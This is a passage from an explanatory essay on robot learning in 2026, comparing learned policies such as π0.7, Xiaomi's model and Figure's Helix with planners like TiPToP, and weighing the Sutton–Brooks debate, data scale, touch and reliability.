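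1. Up to four cameras supply images, each with up to six frames from the last few seconds.
2. A separate policy turns a task such as "clean the kitchen" into the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give the subtasks.
3. For some tasks, an image generator produces pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. It makes new ones when the subtask changes or after four seconds.
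4. The action expert uses all this to generate 50 commands by flow matching, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the program computes the next chunk.

The training data include demonstrations on many types of robot, videos of people doing chores, web data, and recordings of earlier policies at work, including their failures. A network that copied everything equally would copy the failures too, so the company labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the program gives the network the labels for quality 5 and no mistakes. In an experiment on folding T-shirts and shorts, the model trained with labels kept improving as Ai and colleagues added more recordings of lower quality, whereas the model trained without labels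 could get worse.

The same model made espresso, folded laundry and built boxes about as well as separate models that the company had trained for each task. It also folded shirts on a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had collected no folding data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten expert operators who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them before. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, although the people who demonstrated folding on the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper.

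### Unfamiliar rooms and objects

Xiaomi collected its main data without robots. People carried handheld grippers with cameras through homes, shops, factories and offices, and recorded over 100,000 hours of movement. Another model took about two weeks to write descriptions of the recordings. Xiaomi then trained its policy on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from robots, to adapt it to the robots' arms and to ordinary instructions.

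To measure the effect of the first stage, Xiaomi trained versions on up to 20,000 hours of the handheld recordings. It tested them on storing shoes, packing a bag, and tidying a table and a sofa. The robots had trained on these tasks, but the rooms and objects were new. The success rate rose from 26% without the handheld data to 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. A version with twice as many weights reached 79%.

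The American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 rented homes near San Francisco in September 2026. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that the Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that a model without Figure's data on human behaviour had a 9% success rate, and sees a substantial gap between such demonstrations and dependable housework. A robot with a 56% chance of completing each of three chores, independently of the others, would complete all three on only 18% of visits.

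Figure tested its robots on housework in 30 rented homes. 腾讯科技 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, and that a trial counted as a failure if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure had already trained the robots on the three chores (tidying, making beds and folding towels) in other places, so the test shows that learned chores can carry over to new homes, but not that the robots can do new chores.

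Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, changed the surroundings more systematically. They trained a model that predicts future images together with its actions, first on 50,000 hours of video from cameras on people's heads and then on robot demonstrations. On 50 simulated two-arm tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time when the test scenes were as tidy as those in the robot demonstrations. When the simulator varied the lighting, background, clutter and table height, success fell to 69%. A second model, which had also learned from robots in the first stage and received pictures of the goal, fell only from 93% to 85%.

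*Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), by the robotics team of the Chinese company Meituan, reports no such fall. Its model succeeded in 93.2% of tidy scenes and 93.9% of varied ones, but its training included 500 demonstrations per task in varied scenes and only 50 in tidy ones. The contrast fits Pomerleau's experience with ALVINN, which also needed varied training images.

The three experiments with a direct comparison all show a large benefit from the first stage of training:

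| Model | What was new in the test | Success without the first stage | Success with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Rooms and objects | 26% | 75% |
| Helix 2.5 | Homes and objects | 9% | 56% |
| Ma and colleagues' first model | Tablecloths and lighting, on real robots | 2.5% | 67.5% |

Success is much lower on harder tests. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks, some of which require memory, precision or many steps. Meituan's model succeeded in 15.7% of trials, and the best model in Meituan's comparison succeeded in 35%. When asked to align some blocks, Meituan's robot sometimes performed a familiar action instead, picking up the box. Ma and colleagues report a 30.5% success rate for their second model on 20 real tasks, without task-specific training.

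### Choosing actions and movements together

Meanwhile, other researchers kept working on planners. Shakey had used one program to choose its actions and another to find a path, a split that works badly when an action can fail for geometric reasons. Suppose a robot has to put a packet of crackers on a tray, but a drinks can is so close to the packet that the gripper can't fit around it. The symbolic planner returns "pick up the crackers, put them on the tray". The geometric planner then finds no possible grasp, and nothing in the symbolic planner's list of facts explains why.

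Task and motion planning chooses the sequence of actions and the geometry of each motion together. The planner in the example below, cuTAMP, does this in four steps:

1. A symbolic planner lists possible sequences of actions. Each action has preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS, but leaves blanks for the grasp, the placement, the joint angles and the path.
2. For each sequence, the program fills most of the blanks with a large batch of random guesses.
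3. Starting with the most promising sequence, it adjusts all the guesses at once on a graphics processor to remove collisions, unstable placements and positions that the arm cannot reach.
4. If enough guesses meet every condition, a motion planner computes the paths. Otherwise the program tries the next sequence.

In the example, every guess for the short sequence fails because the can blocks all the grasps. A longer sequence that first moves the can to another part of the table works. But the number of possible sequences grows quickly. With six objects and three places to put each one, there are 18 possible moves, so there are 5,832 possible three-move plans, and each may need its own geometric search.

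Most planners of this kind still needed exact shapes for all the objects, which kept them in the laboratory, like Handey.

### TiPToP

Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, removed this requirement by having pretrained networks supply the shapes. The group includes Lozano-Pérez, who had worked on Handey, and Kaelbling, who had worked on Flakey. They did not train the system on any robot data. TiPToP takes one pair of pictures from a camera on the robot's wrist, and each network does one job with them:

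- One estimates the distance to every point, and another proposes grasps.
- A vision-language model names the objects and turns the instruction into a goal such as `On(crackers, tray)`.
- A fourth network outlines each object, so that a program can build a rough solid from its visible points.

cuTAMP then makes a plan, and the arm carries it out without looking again.

Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a version of the policy that Physical Intelligence presented in *π0.5* (2025) as able to work in new places. This version had been trained on 350 hours of demonstrations with the same type of arm. Each system made 165 attempts across 28 scenes, with ten trials in each of the five simulated scenes and five in each of the 23 scenes on real robots.

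| Type of task | Trials per system | TiPToP succeeded | π0.5-DROID succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, no other objects in the way | 40 | 22 | 27 |
| Other objects as distractions | 45 | 27 | 12 |
| Instruction that needs interpreting, such as "largest toy" | 40 | 26 | 10 |
| Several steps or an obstacle | 40 | 23 | 6 |
| All | 165 | 98 (59%) | 55 (33%) |

An outside team at the University of Pennsylvania ran 15 of the real scenes, in which TiPToP succeeded in 56% of trials and the policy in 36%. In the eight scenes that the developers ran themselves, TiPToP succeeded in 70% and the policy in 22.5%. The developers' larger gap may be due to different tasks rather than bias, but the outside team's gap is the safer estimate. TiPToP was also faster in five of the six scenes with published times, and equal in the other. On one simple task, the policy took 32 seconds and TiPToP took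 15, including 7 for perception and planning, whereas STRIPS had needed minutes to plan a few actions.

The policy did better in six scenes:

| Scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cube into a bowl (simulated) | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Banana into a bin (simulated) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Marker onto a tray | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Red cubes onto a plate | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Banana onto the matching plate | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
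| AirPods into a cup | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

TiPToP failed with the bananas because it approximates objects as solids without hollows. It modelled a banana as a thick oval and planned its grasps and placements for that shape. The red cubes often slipped out of the gripper on the way to the plate. The policy could detect this in the next image and pick them up again, but TiPToP continued with its plan, unlike Shakey's PLANEX, which checked the facts after each action.

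Shen and colleagues then ran 173 more trials with TiPToP alone and traced each failure to a part of the system. Of the 55 failures, 31 came from bad grasps, 13 from wrong shapes, 6 from the vision-language model and 5 from the planner, which therefore failed in about 3% of trials. Brooks had blamed the slowness of the early robots on perception and modelling. These were still the weak points of a planning robot 35 years later, along with the lack of feedback. If TiPToP could recover from half of its bad grasps by trying again, its success rate in these trials would rise from 68% to about 77%.

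The comparison has limits. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that both systems seemed able to do, and all of them involved only picking things up and putting them down. TiPToP has no description of a folded shirt, so it could not have attempted shirt folding, one of π0.7's best results. The policy it beat was also an older one. However, the developers could add a new action, wiping a whiteboard, in less than a day. They wrote down its precondition (the robot holds an eraser), its effect (the board is clean) and a routine for the strokes, and the planner then fetched the eraser without further instructions. Teaching a policy a new task usually takes new demonstrations.

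### What is left of behaviour-based control

Herbert behaved much like the policy that picked up the red cubes again. It too could repeat a grasp just because the object was still there, and neither robot had a list of objects or a map. *Meituan-Robotics-0* uses Brooks's word "reactive" for its low-level policy, because the policy chooses each chunk of actions from the current images alone.

Like Herbert, it cannot use anything that has left its view. Meituan's team dealt with this weakness in much the same way as the builders of three-layer robots. One program describes what the cameras show, another stores important events, and a planner changes the current subtask if something has gone wrong or a condition is not met. The policy keeps moving the arms while these programs run.

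Figure's robots also have layered controllers. *Helix* describes a policy that issues commands 200 times a second, below a slower vision-language model that interprets the scene and the instruction. *Introducing Helix 02* describes an additional layer, which Figure trained in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once.

Despite this likeness, the newer systems are built differently. Brooks's robots consisted of hand-written modules, and Genghis could still walk with the modules added later switched off. Figure's policy connects all the sensors to all the joints in a single network, so nobody can remove one skill or test it separately from the rest. Training the network on a new task may change any of its weights. In this respect such policies descend from ALVINN.

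Policies like π0.7 learn first from text and pictures on the web and then by copying people, a source of ability that Brooks had not expected to matter. They have explicit goals, and π0.7 can use generated pictures of the near future, a form of prediction that the subsumption robots lacked.

The clearest difference is in following advice, which a robot built only from reflexes could not do and which Kirsh had listed in 1991 among the tasks that need concepts. Physical Intelligence had no robot recordings of anyone loading an air fryer, and telling π0.7 to cook a sweet potato did not work. A person then talked it through the job with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato". The company used these instructions to train the policy that chooses subtasks, and the robot then did the job about as well without the person.

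### Computation and human design

The best-known explanation of why learning methods became dominant is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published in March 2019. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that use more computing power eventually do much better. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

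Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that networks meant to do without human knowledge still relied on people, who had designed features such as the shared weights of convolutional networks and had collected and labelled the training images. He added that computer chips were no longer improving at their old pace, and that evaluations of a method should count the energy and human effort it takes.

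The results of 2026 support the general direction of Sutton's argument. Ma and colleagues trained models on between 100 and 50,000 hours of human video and found that success in unfamiliar scenes rose linearly with the logarithm of the hours. Progress was steady, but each further gain of the same size took several times as much data as the one before. At Xiaomi, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added six percentage points.

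They also support Brooks's point about how much people still have to design. Ma and colleagues started with 104,000 hours of video and discarded more than half of it, removing idle periods and unreliable hand positions. They also had to make different datasets agree on which way a wrist points. More varied tasks and places helped more than additional hours of the same ones. At Physical Intelligence, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data did much more harm than removing a random fifth. The benefit of scale therefore depended on people's decisions about which data to collect.

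TiPToP is consistent with Sutton's argument, which named both search and learning as methods that benefit from more computing power. Its planner, cuTAMP, searches by adjusting thousands of candidate solutions in parallel on a graphics processor. TiPToP contradicts a narrower view, popular among robotics companies, that one network trained to turn camera images into motor commands is the best use of the available computing power for every task.

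### The data gap

In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, who led the Dex-Net project at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that robots could soon repeat the success of language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and argued that no comparable amount of data existed for robots. He recommended using conventional engineering to make robots useful first, so that they could collect data while they worked.

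On this measure, the gap was still very wide in late 2026. If the reading never stops, 100,000 years is about 877 million hours. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to 11 years. Ma and colleagues mention a project, Dyna-2, with a million hours of video from people's viewpoint, which is 114 years. But collection is speeding up. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure's dataset grows by about 35 minutes every second. At that rate, it would take

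`100,000 years × 60 / (35 / 60 × 3,600) …`

`… / 60 = 100,000 years / 2,100 ≈ 48 years`

to reach Goldberg's figure, because 35 minutes is 2,100 seconds. Nobody has shown that robots need that much, or that an hour of video is worth an hour of reading. It is also unclear how well recordings of people can replace recordings of robots. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human data to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on the 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. That is a clear gain, but a modest one for four times as much data.

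Goldberg's advice fits planners like TiPToP, which work without demonstrations. A company could put a robot to work with such a planner and train a policy on recordings of the robot's successful runs.

### Touch

Brooks objected to the kind of data as well as the amount. In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that videos of people's hands leave out what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people whose fingertips are numb take several times as long to light a match. He wrote that good ways to record sound and pictures existed before learning succeeded in speech and image recognition, but that there is no comparable tradition for touch. He predicted that in 15 years most successful "humanoids" would have wheels and specialised hands, and that much of the money spent on today's humanoids would be lost.

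Robots have since done more without touch than the essay might suggest. Robots controlled by π0.7 fold shirts and peel vegetables with simple two-finger grippers, using camera images and joint positions. Meituan's robot plugged in a network cable in 70% of trials. However, these tasks don't require everything a human hand can do, and Brooks's argument was about hands. Figure, one of the companies he criticised, has since added touch sensors to its robots' fingertips. His forecast about wheels and money runs to 2040.

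### Reliability

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), Kyle Vedder, who also worked on π0.7, argues that robot learning will follow the path of language models. He expects companies to first train large models to imitate people, and then improve them by reinforcement learning in simulation. People cannot keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task, so he expects the second stage to be what makes robots reliable. He cites OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which can control robots on basic tasks without special training, as evidence that general models are absorbing the field.

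Xiaomi, Figure and Physical Intelligence already do what the first half of this forecast describes. The second half is less certain. Figure trained one layer of its controller entirely in simulation, but cloth, cables and loose parts are harder to simulate than a robot's own body. Meituan's experience supports Vedder's complaint about corrections, because the network cable task alone took 200 demonstrations and 450 episodes with human corrections. On that task, learning directly from the corrections worked better than a reinforcement learning method that used the same recordings. Neither method used simulation, so the result does not test his proposal.

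Companies that sell these models still expect customers to train them further. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026), Physical Intelligence offers its latest models over the internet. Customers upload data from their own robots and adapt a model to the job before putting it to work.
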